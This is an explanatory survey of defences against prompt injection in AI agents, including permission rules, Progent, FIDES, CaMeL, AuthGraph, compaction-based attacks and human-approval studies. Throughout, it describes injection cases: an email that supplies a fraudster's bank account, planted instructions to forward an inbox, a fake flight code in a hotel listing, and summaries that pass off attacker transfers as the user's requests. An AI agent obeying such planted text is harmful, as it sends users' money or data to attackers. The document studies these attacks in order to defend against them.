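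Default deny also helps, as long as it stays in force. When Pheo's gate doesn't recognise a risky command, it usually treats it as an ordinary shell command, a class it initially holds for approval. After enough approvals, the operator can let that class run unattended, and disguised commands would then run without approval too.

The gate only partly meets Anderson's requirements. It runs on the same machine as the agent, and Taneja and Weber acknowledge that an agent with shell access could edit the configuration that switches the gate on. The gate's patterns are also proprietary, so outsiders can test it but can't inspect how it works.

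### Rules that fit the task

The payment rules can stay the same for months, but a general-purpose agent gets a new task every few minutes, and nobody could prepare specific rules for every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to post a comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for software projects, saying that the work is done. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent only needs to read it.

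In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the permissions before the agent reads any outside content. The model receives the user's request and a list of tools, and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary software then checks every call. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent normally gets an explanation of the block so it can try another way to finish the task.

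The difficulty is that a task can change legitimately. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs three more tools. An attack then also arrives by email, because one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require another tool.

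Progent doesn't try to tell them apart. If *P* is the current set of rules, *P*′ a proposed replacement, and *A*(*P*) the set of all calls that *P* allows, the replacement takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't. A solver, a program that decides logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Restricting Slack messages to the user's own account passes this test. Adding the three tools or the email tool doesn't, so both changes need approval. An attacker may fool the model that writes the rules, but can't use it to give the agent new powers unless someone approves them.

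On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark for attacks on agents, Progent cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks as before. These results do little to test the approval step, because Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The improvement came from the rules the language model wrote, which carry no guarantee. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone reduced the share of successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed those rules and every later expansion, no attack succeeded.

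Approval needn't take much time, since only 6% of the rule updates in the AgentDojo tests expanded the agent's permissions and the rest took effect automatically. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver can detect that a change gives the agent more power, but it can't determine whether the user's task requires it, so the reviewer has to judge that correctly.

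Operators can also add fixed rules to Progent that override the rules for a particular task. The payee list belongs among the fixed rules, because a persuasive email might influence the task's rules but can't change the fixed ones.

### Keeping three powers apart

An operator can also restrict the combination of powers an agent has, without writing a rule for each action. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can then use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to find private data and send it out. This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three.

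Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), as reported in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. The rule covers more than data theft, since a payment changes state even if no data leaks. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

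The office assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' emails, has access to the firm's accounts and sends money. The firm could divide the work between two sessions. The first would read the mailbox and list the invoices due, without access to the accounts or the payment tool. The second would have both of these but no access to email. This helps only if the account number in the email doesn't travel along with the list. The first session should therefore pass on only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, so that the second has to look up the account in the firm's records. (Labels that follow data through an agent, which belong with provenance, can enforce this more generally.)

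The Rule of Two is attractive because an operator can apply it by looking at an agent's tools, without predicting particular attacks, but it is crude. The diagram on Conffab's page goes too far in labelling any combination of two properties "safe". An assistant that can read emails and accounts but can't pay anyone might still tell the employee that the supplier has changed banks, and she might make the transfer herself. The rule is worded more modestly, as a way to avoid only the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

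### What the rules cost

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people make mistakes when they must translate what they want into a very different specification language. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* raises the same problem with Progent's handwritten rules, even though Progent includes tools that check them for certain errors. Having a language model write the rules saves work, but someone still has to trust or review them.

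Rules also interrupt people. In Taneja and Weber's third experiment, the gate held or blocked 170 commands, or 3.2 per skill. The gate had assigned the right class in 49 of the 50 holds that Taneja and Weber checked. Of the 170 commands, 145 were ordinary shell commands, and letting those run unattended would reduce interruptions to about 0.5 per skill. But disguised commands also tend to fall into this class, so the operator would lose some protection.

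Tight rules can also block useful work. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that removes unnecessary tools before the task starts. That defence let the agent complete fewer tasks and stopped fewer attacks, because it can only allow every use of a tool or none. To let the agent email Alice, it has to let the agent email anyone. More detailed rules can therefore improve both safety and usefulness, but someone has to write and maintain them. Broad rules, such as Claude Code's standing permission to edit project files, are more convenient but protect less.

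The effort is easiest to justify where a few actions could do most of the damage. The firm already keeps its suppliers' bank details for accounting, so the payee list needs one rule and almost no new data. A programming agent that runs hundreds of different commands is much harder to cover. Its operator might write strict rules for deleting data, reading credentials and publishing code, and confine everything else to a sandbox.

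### Harm within the rules

An action can comply with every rule and still do harm. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the privileges the task requires. If a user asks an agent to choose and buy a product, a seller might use its web page to trick the agent into preferring its product, and the rules would allow the purchase. Progent also doesn't cover attacks that only change what the agent tells the user.

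Taneja and Weber describe similar gaps in their own gate. One skill sends messages to an address fixed in its instructions, and another gives the agent far more private data than its purpose requires. Each action looks ordinary by itself, so a gate that checks single commands has no reason to block it. A scanner that reads the whole skill could detect the mismatch, so its verdict would add information that permissions don't provide.

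The payee list has similar gaps. In the running example, it blocks the €12,000 transfer to the new account even if every detector judged the email safe. This protects the firm's money if the email is fraudulent, but if the supplier really has changed banks, the invoice stays unpaid until someone updates the records. The list can't distinguish the two cases, but with it the firm risks a late payment instead of losing €12,000.

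A listed supplier could still send an inflated invoice, or the same invoice twice. It could also persuade the assistant to pay another supplier's invoice into its own account, unless the rule requires the account to belong to the supplier named on the invoice. The firm can add rules, for example that each amount must match an order and that the assistant may pay each invoice number only once. Each added rule prevents some frauds but creates exceptions that an employee has to handle, such as a legitimate delivery charge that wasn't in the order.

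An attacker can also gain control of an approved destination, for example by registering a permitted web domain after its owner lets it expire. And a fraudster who knows about the payee list has a reason to write to the employee who maintains it. The rules allow her, but not the assistant, to change a supplier's account number. They don't help her decide whether the new number belongs to the supplier. For that, she needs to know where the number came from.

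## What does knowing the source of code and data add?

Knowing where a new account number came from helps the employee who maintains the payee list decide how much to trust it, since a number from a signed contract deserves more trust than one from yesterday's email. An operator can keep two kinds of provenance record for an agent. The first records who published the skills and tools the operator installs, which version is running and what has changed since. The second records which email, web page or database each value in a session came from.

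### Who published a skill

A digital signature ties a skill to its publisher. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the skill changes, and signs it with a private key that only the publisher should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these files. A valid signature therefore rules out tampering after signing, but it doesn't show that the publisher is honest or that nobody has stolen the key. Xiong and Zhang say that signed records of how software was produced certify something narrow and don't certify that the software is safe.

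ClawHub didn't yet sign skills when Koc and colleagues described its review process. They show signing as a proposed last step, after scanning, evaluation and a "skill card" that documents the skill.

Hashes are useful even without signatures, because a scanner's verdict applies to only one version of a skill. An operator can record the hash of the version that passed the scan and refuse to run any other until someone has checked the update. Koc and colleagues cite research on "rug pull" attacks, in which an update makes a tool malicious. They also cite a study of over 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which found that developers changed the software behind a skill after Amazon had approved it.

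A skill's hash or signature does not cover code downloaded later. The 658 skills in which Taneja and Weber found instructions to download and run code could all have valid signatures, but whoever controls the download could still replace that code without changing the skill.

### What a publisher's record is worth

Provenance can expose malicious skills that scanners miss. On ClawHub, no scanner supported 50 of the 206 malicious verdicts (24.3%), and provenance was part of the evidence behind those 50. The registry's review also used metadata and moderation history, and the published figures don't separate these from provenance, so it's unclear how many of the 50 verdicts depended on the publisher's identity. Some malicious verdicts have little to do with who published the skill. One went to a browser skill that openly promotes getting past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. A registry may refuse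 to distribute such a skill whoever wrote it.

A maintainer's good reputation can also mislead. An operator who exempted known maintainers from scanning would have installed the television skill that the registry rated suspicious, without learning that it can receive commands through the messaging service Telegram with no clear access control.

Most publishers on ClawHub have no such reputation. Xiong and Zhang found that 99.8% of listings name an owner, but 78% have neither a star nor a comment. They also tested whether seven simple features, including downloads, stars and number of versions, were associated with a skill staying listed. Among all 65,175 skills listed in June 2026, those still listed in July tended to have more downloads. The result reversed when they looked only at the 31,031 skills created by their March cutoff and adjusted for age. In that group, skills with downloads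 one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale) had about half the odds of still being listed. Stars were also negatively associated with staying listed, and none of the seven features remained positively associated with it.

Staying listed is a poor measure of safety, since 97.5% of the June skills were still listed in July and an author may withdraw a harmless skill. Download counts didn't consistently predict even whether a skill stayed listed, which is a much simpler outcome than safety, so the result gives operators no reason to treat them as evidence of safety. It doesn't show that popular skills are dangerous either.

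### Labels that follow data

For data, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach labels to everything an agent processes. The simplest labels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The user's request is normally trusted, and the result of a public web search is untrusted. If the agent derives a value *z* from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*), where T ⊔ U = U

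The symbol ⊔ is called a join, and here it selects the less trusted of the two labels. A total is therefore untrusted if even one of its figures came from an untrusted email.

Another label lists who may read a value. When two values are combined, the result's label keeps only the names on both lists. For example, if the manager and the bookkeeper may read one document, and the bookkeeper and the supplier may read another, only the bookkeeper may read a text that combines them.

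Language models make this harder because nobody can tell precisely which parts of its input a model used. Costa and colleagues therefore assume that it used everything. If one document in the model's context is untrusted, they treat everything the model writes next as untrusted too.

Ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe a policy that allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted. Another policy allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. This second policy doesn't by itself prevent an injection from triggering a message, but it limits what the message can reveal.

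### From the email to the payment tool

In the running example, the mail tool labels the supplier's email untrusted, because anyone can write to the mailbox. A model then copies the account number from the email, and the number stays untrusted. If the assistant proposes a payment to that account, the check might have the following information.

| Part of the payment call | Where it came from | Label | Must be trusted? |
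|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | The employee's request | Trusted | Yes |
| Amount, €12,000 | The firm's invoice records | Trusted | Yes |
| Account number | The supplier's email | Untrusted | Yes |
| Reference text | The supplier's email | Untrusted | No |

The account number fails the check, so the software refuses the payment or refers it to a person. If the assistant had taken the number from the firm's supplier records, the payment would have gone through. The untrusted reference text is harmless because it doesn't affect where the money goes. Costa and colleagues make the same distinction for a messaging tool. The recipient must come from a trusted source, but the message may draw on a web search.

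The payee list from the previous section would also stop this payment. If the employee types a new account number into her request, the list would still block the payment, even though the number is labelled as trusted because it came from her. Labels can also protect tools that have no list of approved destinations.

### CaMeL and FIDES

The table assumes the model that decided to pay hadn't read the email. If it had, everything it proposed afterwards would be untrusted, and the check would refuse even a payment to the supplier's old account. The CaMeL and FIDES systems avoid this by dividing the work between two models, a design Willison proposed in 2023. A planner chooses the actions and normally doesn't see untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but can't call tools.

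Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes its design. The planner reads only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. For the office assistant, the program might list the invoices due, look up each supplier's account and pay it. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from an email, the quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter stores the result with a record of its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call. An injection in the email can mislead the quarantined model about a fact, but it can't give the planner new instructions.

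FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the planner choose each step as it goes. If a tool returns data that would make the planner's context less trusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data. It can also open the variable, which makes its context untrusted, or have the quarantined model answer a question about the data in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, so a policy may allow that answer to influence an action.

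The assistant could use this to ask whether the email announces new bank details, and hold the payment if the answer is yes. A hostile email could cause a wrong answer, but it couldn't insert an account number into a yes-or-no answer.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, some attacks succeeded, so hiding the data wasn't enough on its own. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Without the checks, its extra mechanisms reduced task completion by 6.3%. FIDES's security guarantee covers only data that flows directly into a tool call, so an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the data it has read.

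CaMeL can have larger drawbacks. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports tests of it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed 53% of tasks, compared with 79% without a defence, and took about nine times as long. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, CaMeL again stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Wang and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own system, suggest that CaMeL controls data flow too strictly for open-ended tasks.

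CaMeL's results also depend on how well the operator has documented the tools. The planner writes code to process a tool's output before the tool has returned any, so the tool's description must specify the exact output format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that adding the format was necessary for reasonable task completion, and describes the work as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

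### When everything becomes untrusted

The usual objection to labelling data as trusted or untrusted is that the untrusted label spreads. When an agent summarises an untrusted email and uses the summary to plan its next step, the summary and the plan become untrusted too, and soon everything the agent works with is. If the check then refuses every action, the agent is useless, and if it asks a person to confirm each one, the labels seem to have saved no work.

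In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that many agents already ask for human approval before every consequential action, so that practice is the fair baseline. They measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents using OpenAI's o3-mini could complete without human approval.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
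| Asks only when a label check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Even in their simplest form, labels increased the agent's independence, because it no longer had to ask about actions that passed the check. Prudentia is Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, built on FIDES. It has access to the policies and the label of its context, and it must justify opening a variable before doing so. Microsoft produced both FIDES and the comparison, and other figures are less favourable. Wang and colleagues put FIDES's task completion at only about 25%.

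How far labels spread depends on the task. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which a browser agent has to post a comment or upvote a post on a page containing an attack. The agent can do this without reading any user's post, so everything untrusted stayed hidden. No attack succeeded, and the agent never had to ask for approval. Paying the invoices that the firm's own records list as due is similar. "Deal with the emails from our suppliers" is much harder, because the right actions depend on what the emails say.

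Prudentia can ask the user to endorse an untrusted document in such cases, which changes its label to trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But an endorsement covers everything in an email, so a user who overlooks an eleventh, hostile item approves that too. Kolluri and colleagues counted requests for approval in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would agree, so their results don't show how often people endorse something harmful.

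### Comparing an argument's source with the request

Labeling data only as trusted or untrusted can be too coarse. An agent that books travel has to use flight codes from an outside search service, so its operator can't forbid outside data in bookings. But the agent shouldn't take a flight code from a hotel listing. In Wang and colleagues' example, an attacker puts a fake "special offer" in a hotel listing, with the flight code EVIL-123. The agent calls the correct booking tool and the code looks like any other, so the attack can be recognized only by where the code came from.

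AuthGraph compares the agent's actions with what the user authorised. Before the agent reads any outside data, a planning model uses the user's request and the list of tools to write down the expected tool calls and the permitted source for each sensitive argument. A flight code, for example, must come from the flight search. As the agent works, a second model records its actions, and a checker compares this record with the plan. If the agent tries to book flight EVIL-123, the checker looks for that code in the flight search's original output, doesn't find it, and blocks the booking.

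For the office assistant, the plan would require account numbers to come from the supplier records. The checker would then reject the number in the email even if every detector had passed it.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 40% to 1%, while the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 79% to 76%. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 39% to 2% and task completion from 53% to 51%. Without the check on argument sources, 18% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded, so comparing tool names alone would have let many attacks through.

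AuthGraph gives weaker guarantees than CaMeL or FIDES because some of its decisions depend on language models, which act as detectors and make the usual errors. It uses one model to classify whether an unexpected tool call is a reasonable extra step, and another to check whether a value derives from the permitted source when the exact text doesn't appear there.

*APEX* (2026) also fixes what the user has authorised before the agent sees untrusted content, and checks actions against it just before they take effect. It reconstructs how each argument in an action could legitimately have arisen from the request and the tool results. It does this instead of attaching labels to data, on the grounds that labels can be lost or diluted as a model transforms the values. When untrusted text contains an account number or address that the task doesn't need, APEX can replace it with a unique random token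 as a decoy. If the token later appears in a proposed action, the agent must have used information it didn't need for the task. *APEX* reports no successful attacks on five of six benchmarks and a 0.56% attack success rate on the sixth, all in its developers' own tests.

Both methods depend on what the user asked for. If the employee writes "pay the invoice using the details in the supplier's email", the email becomes the authorised source, so a provenance check would not reject the number.

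### When a summary erases the source

An agent can also lose track of where text came from. When a long session nears the model's context limit, the software has a model summarise the earlier conversation, a step called compaction. The summary mixes the user's words with text from emails, web pages and tools. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic compactions in the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user.

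This undermines systems that derive permissions from the user's request. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent, the permission system described in the previous section, blocks the transfer. The summary then lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's next request and writes a rule that permits one transfer, to the attacker's account.

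Progent's own software writes its policy only once per session, which would prevent this. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for every request, because an agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy and in 41 of 60 when the policy changed.

Another of their tests closely resembles the supplier's email. The user gives the agent a landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which contains a different account number but no instructions. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Policies that GPT-4o derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, and those from the newer GPT-5.5 did so in 59%. When either model derived policies from the user's own messages, none allowed that payment.

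Better summaries help only with some attacks. The newer models that wrote summaries for Fei and colleagues marked planted instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. They rarely marked a plain account number, since it looks just like a genuine one. Fei and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any system that sees only text, without a record of who wrote it. Let *p*ₗ be the probability that the system accepts a value when a legitimate source wrote the record containing it, and *p*ₐ the probability when an attacker did. Then

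*p*ₗ − *p*ₐ ≤ TV(*P*ₗ, *P*ₐ)

Here *P*ₗ and *P*ₐ are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases, and TV (total variation distance) measures how different they are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If an attacker imitates genuine records perfectly, the distance is 0 and the system accepts forged account numbers as often as real ones.

Their remedy gives the agent and the permission system different inputs. The agent reads the summary, while the permission system receives only the user's own messages, word for word. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives, and later checks that the messages are complete, unaltered and in order. If the check fails, the agent is not allowed to act. In 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, seven attacker actions succeeded when the permission system read the summary, and none did with the remedy in place.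 The number of completed tasks rose from 9 to 13, or to 19 when the software also presented the summary to the agent as a tool result. Without compaction, the agent completed 27.

OpenAI has made a simpler change to the reviewer in Codex, which now attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues rewrote a stored session so that its summary falsely listed a payment to the attacker as a pending request from the user. The earlier version of the reviewer approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the later version approved none. But in Fei and colleagues' own imitation of this approach, an attacker who could write to the agent's stored files could pass off copied records as the user's messages.

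Compaction had less effect on CaMeL, which ties authority to individual values. The attacker's action succeeded in 3 of 36 banking episodes after compaction, and in none when Fei and colleagues removed the injection from the summary.

### Trusted sources and false statements

All these systems depend on someone deciding which sources to trust. Kolluri and colleagues assume, as CaMeL and FIDES do, that the user, the planner and the tools themselves are trustworthy, and they exclude attacks hidden in tool descriptions. A system that treats a hostile skill's instructions as part of the agent's configuration would therefore trust that skill. The provenance of data depends on the provenance of code, because labels on data are only as reliable as the software that creates and checks them.

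A trusted source can also be compromised later. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker tampers with the flight search itself, a false flight code passes AuthGraph's check because it comes from the permitted tool. Similarly, if a fraudster persuades the employee to change the supplier's account number in the firm's records, the assistant will retrieve the false number from a trusted source.

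An operator can reduce this risk by assigning trust to individual fields rather than to whole tools. Fei and colleagues recommend this because a trusted tool may return text that somebody else wrote. The firm might trust the account number in a supplier record, which only its staff can change, but not the notes field, which includes text copied from the supplier's emails. Records of origin also help after a compromise. If the firm learns that someone broke into its supplier records on Monday, it can find every later payment that used an account number from those records.

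Knowing where a statement came from does not show whether it is true. If a fraudster has taken over the supplier's mailbox, the email comes from the usual address and server, and the firm may have exchanged messages with that address for years. *APEX* excludes a similar case, in which the user authorises a reply based on an email thread whose content the attacker controls, and attributes the problem to the user's own authorisation.

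As long as the firm labels all incoming email untrusted, the assistant still can't use the new account number. The firm may find this inconvenient and decide to trust emails from established suppliers. The label would then record the source correctly, but the check would let the assistant send €12,000 to the fraudster.

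## When does asking the user help?

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to pay this week's invoices, and one of the payments would go to a new account. Her request doesn't show whether she wants that payment made, and neither do the firm's rules or the record of where the account number came from. The assistant can only find out by asking her.

Asking the user helps most when an instruction is vague. Anthropic gives the example of a programmer who tells Claude Code to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to a program). The agent might try to do this by forcibly overwriting earlier work. The programmer can say whether the instruction covers that, which the agent's classifier would otherwise have to infer.

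Asking is less useful for finding out whether the new account belongs to the supplier. If the employee approves the payment without checking who owns the account, her approval shows only that she wants the payment made.

### What people approve

Older research on security warnings gave little reason to expect users to answer prompts carefully. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of this research, which found that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that many accepted consent dialogs out of habit if they looked like familiar boilerplate. This is partly habituation, the tendency to respond less to a signal after seeing it many times.

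Anthropic looked for the same effect in a study of 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission prompt per coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, but they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own at risk. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked through them faster from the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the classifier it compared with the testers.

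The testers would also have added little to that classifier. They refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, compared with 15% of the commands it caught. Using both would have reduced the share of missed commands from 11.0% to 10.4%. People and classifiers can therefore miss the same things, just as two scanners can.

People outside the software industry did better in a different test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the requests for those seven. The table shows their decisions on five of those actions.

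| Action outside the task | Approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. A traveller may be glad that the agent offered to call the airport, even if they had never thought of asking it to. Yan distinguishes what the task required from what the participant wanted. Excluding the airport call, the approval rate falls to 32%, which is still high for a group that included people who let the agent read private messages for no task-related reason.

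In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the requests that broke the user's instructions. Half of the requests in that study were bad, compared with seven of 18 in Yan's and one per session in Anthropic's. People approved bad requests most often in the study where such requests were rarest, which fits habituation, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that rarity was the cause.

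People also often fail to notice when an agent has been misled. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did realistic tasks with a compromised agent. In one task, they chose a job candidate after a note hidden in a CV had biased the agent. The share who noticed a problem was 8.6% with only a static notice about risks, 20.0% with a reminder that stayed on the screen, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work. Participants with advanced technical expertise did no better than the others. Many who missed the attack said they trusted the agent more afterwards, and some took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them.

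### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and an earlier post put the figure at 93%. Such figures often serve as evidence that users click without reading, but the rate alone doesn't show this. If a share *b* of requests is bad, and a user approves a share *g* of the harmless requests and *d* of the bad ones, the overall approval rate is

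(1 − *b*)*g* + *bd*

Suppose that 1% of requests are bad and that two users each approve 98% of the harmless ones. A careful user who refuses every bad request has an overall approval rate of 97.0%. A careless user who approves 86% of the bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, has a rate of 97.9%. The overall approval rate therefore barely distinguishes the careful user from the careless one.

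Most requests seem to be legitimate. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's programming agent needed permission to leave the sandbox, and the automated reviewer approved 713 of them. If its judgements were about right, a person who read every request carefully would also have approved about 99%. Anthropic also thinks that most of its permission prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

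Anthropic contrasts the 97% with plan approval in Claude Code, where users reject 39% of the plans presented to them. This suggests that people do read some requests, though a programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach.

The steps users take to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, nearly half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI staff let the agent run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the agent's actions had run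 under automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

Users who turn off prompts may still be supervising the agent. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. Interrupting works for a long programming job that someone is watching, but it would be too late for a bank transfer, which takes effect in one step.

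Software can't safely infer a user's wishes from repeated approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that such approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust.

### Asking fewer questions

Yan's study gives little support for the idea that people read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. Another group of 35 participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they approved 66.8% of the requests for actions outside the task, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every request.

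The 66.8% covers only actions that a participant's own rules had left open, so it isn't a fair comparison by itself. But the rules group also did worse overall. It blocked 39.6% of the actions outside the task, including those that "never" rules stopped automatically, while the group that decided on everything blocked 59.6%. Recruitment may partly explain the difference, because Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended.

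The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the agent has proposed a specific, plausible action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Participants in this group still felt about as much in control as those in the other groups.

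An operator who already knows that an action is never acceptable should therefore forbid it, even if asking seems more flexible. Commercial agents don't always make that easy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five of them in early summer 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they had little control over. In ChatGPT's chat mode, the study found no way to approve an action in advance.

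Li and colleagues' results suggest that asking helps when the user can easily check the answer. Their interrupting alert raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, where checking a result was easy. In an email task, where participants had to judge whether messages were authentic, the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%. The alert group had just 60 people, so the figures for single tasks are rough. Still, the email task most resembles the supplier's message, so an alert that only warns the employee to be careful would probably do little.

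### What a useful request contains

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a request matters. In one scenario, which is close to the running example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted and the file has an ordinary name. A reviewer can recognise the problem only if they know what went into the file and what the user originally asked for.

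Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions. Each group saw a different amount of information.

| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The tool's exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
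| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last version quoted the user's instruction, displayed the exact action and briefly stated its consequences, with links to the supporting events. Most of the improvement came from showing the facts at all. The estimated further gain from organising them was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. Even with the best version, about a quarter of the bad requests got through, and it took twice as long to read as the short description.

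These results and the other studies suggest that a request should state exactly what the action will do, since a command alone can be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The request should also show the values that determine the harm, such as the account number and the amount, and where each came from. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user can undo the action, because this may differ greatly between two actions of the same type.

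Ordinary software outside the model has to write the confirmation request. If the email has misled the assistant, it will describe the payment as the email does, and may call the fraudster's account "the supplier's new account". Hossain and colleagues' system therefore records the agent's tool calls, with their inputs and effects, and never relies on the agent's description of them. It also ties an approval to the inputs the user reviewed. If the account number changes after she clicks "approve", the approval no longer applies.

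A poor confirmation request might read: "Pay your supplier's outstanding invoice using its updated bank details?" This presents the email's claim as a fact and leaves out the account number. The employee wants to pay the invoice, so she will probably approve.

Software could compose a better request from the payment tool's inputs, the supplier records and the provenance labels. The details here are invented.

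| Part of the request | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Consequence | €12,000 would go to an account that the firm has never paid |
| Your instruction | "Pay the invoices due this week" |
| Account in this payment | Ends in 4471; source: an email received on Tuesday |
| Account on file | Ends in 0926; used for the last 14 payments to this supplier |
| Can you undo it? | The firm can't reverse the transfer once the bank has sent it |
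| How to check | Call the supplier on the number in the firm's own records, shown here |
| Choices | Hold the payment; cancel it; confirm the new account after calling |
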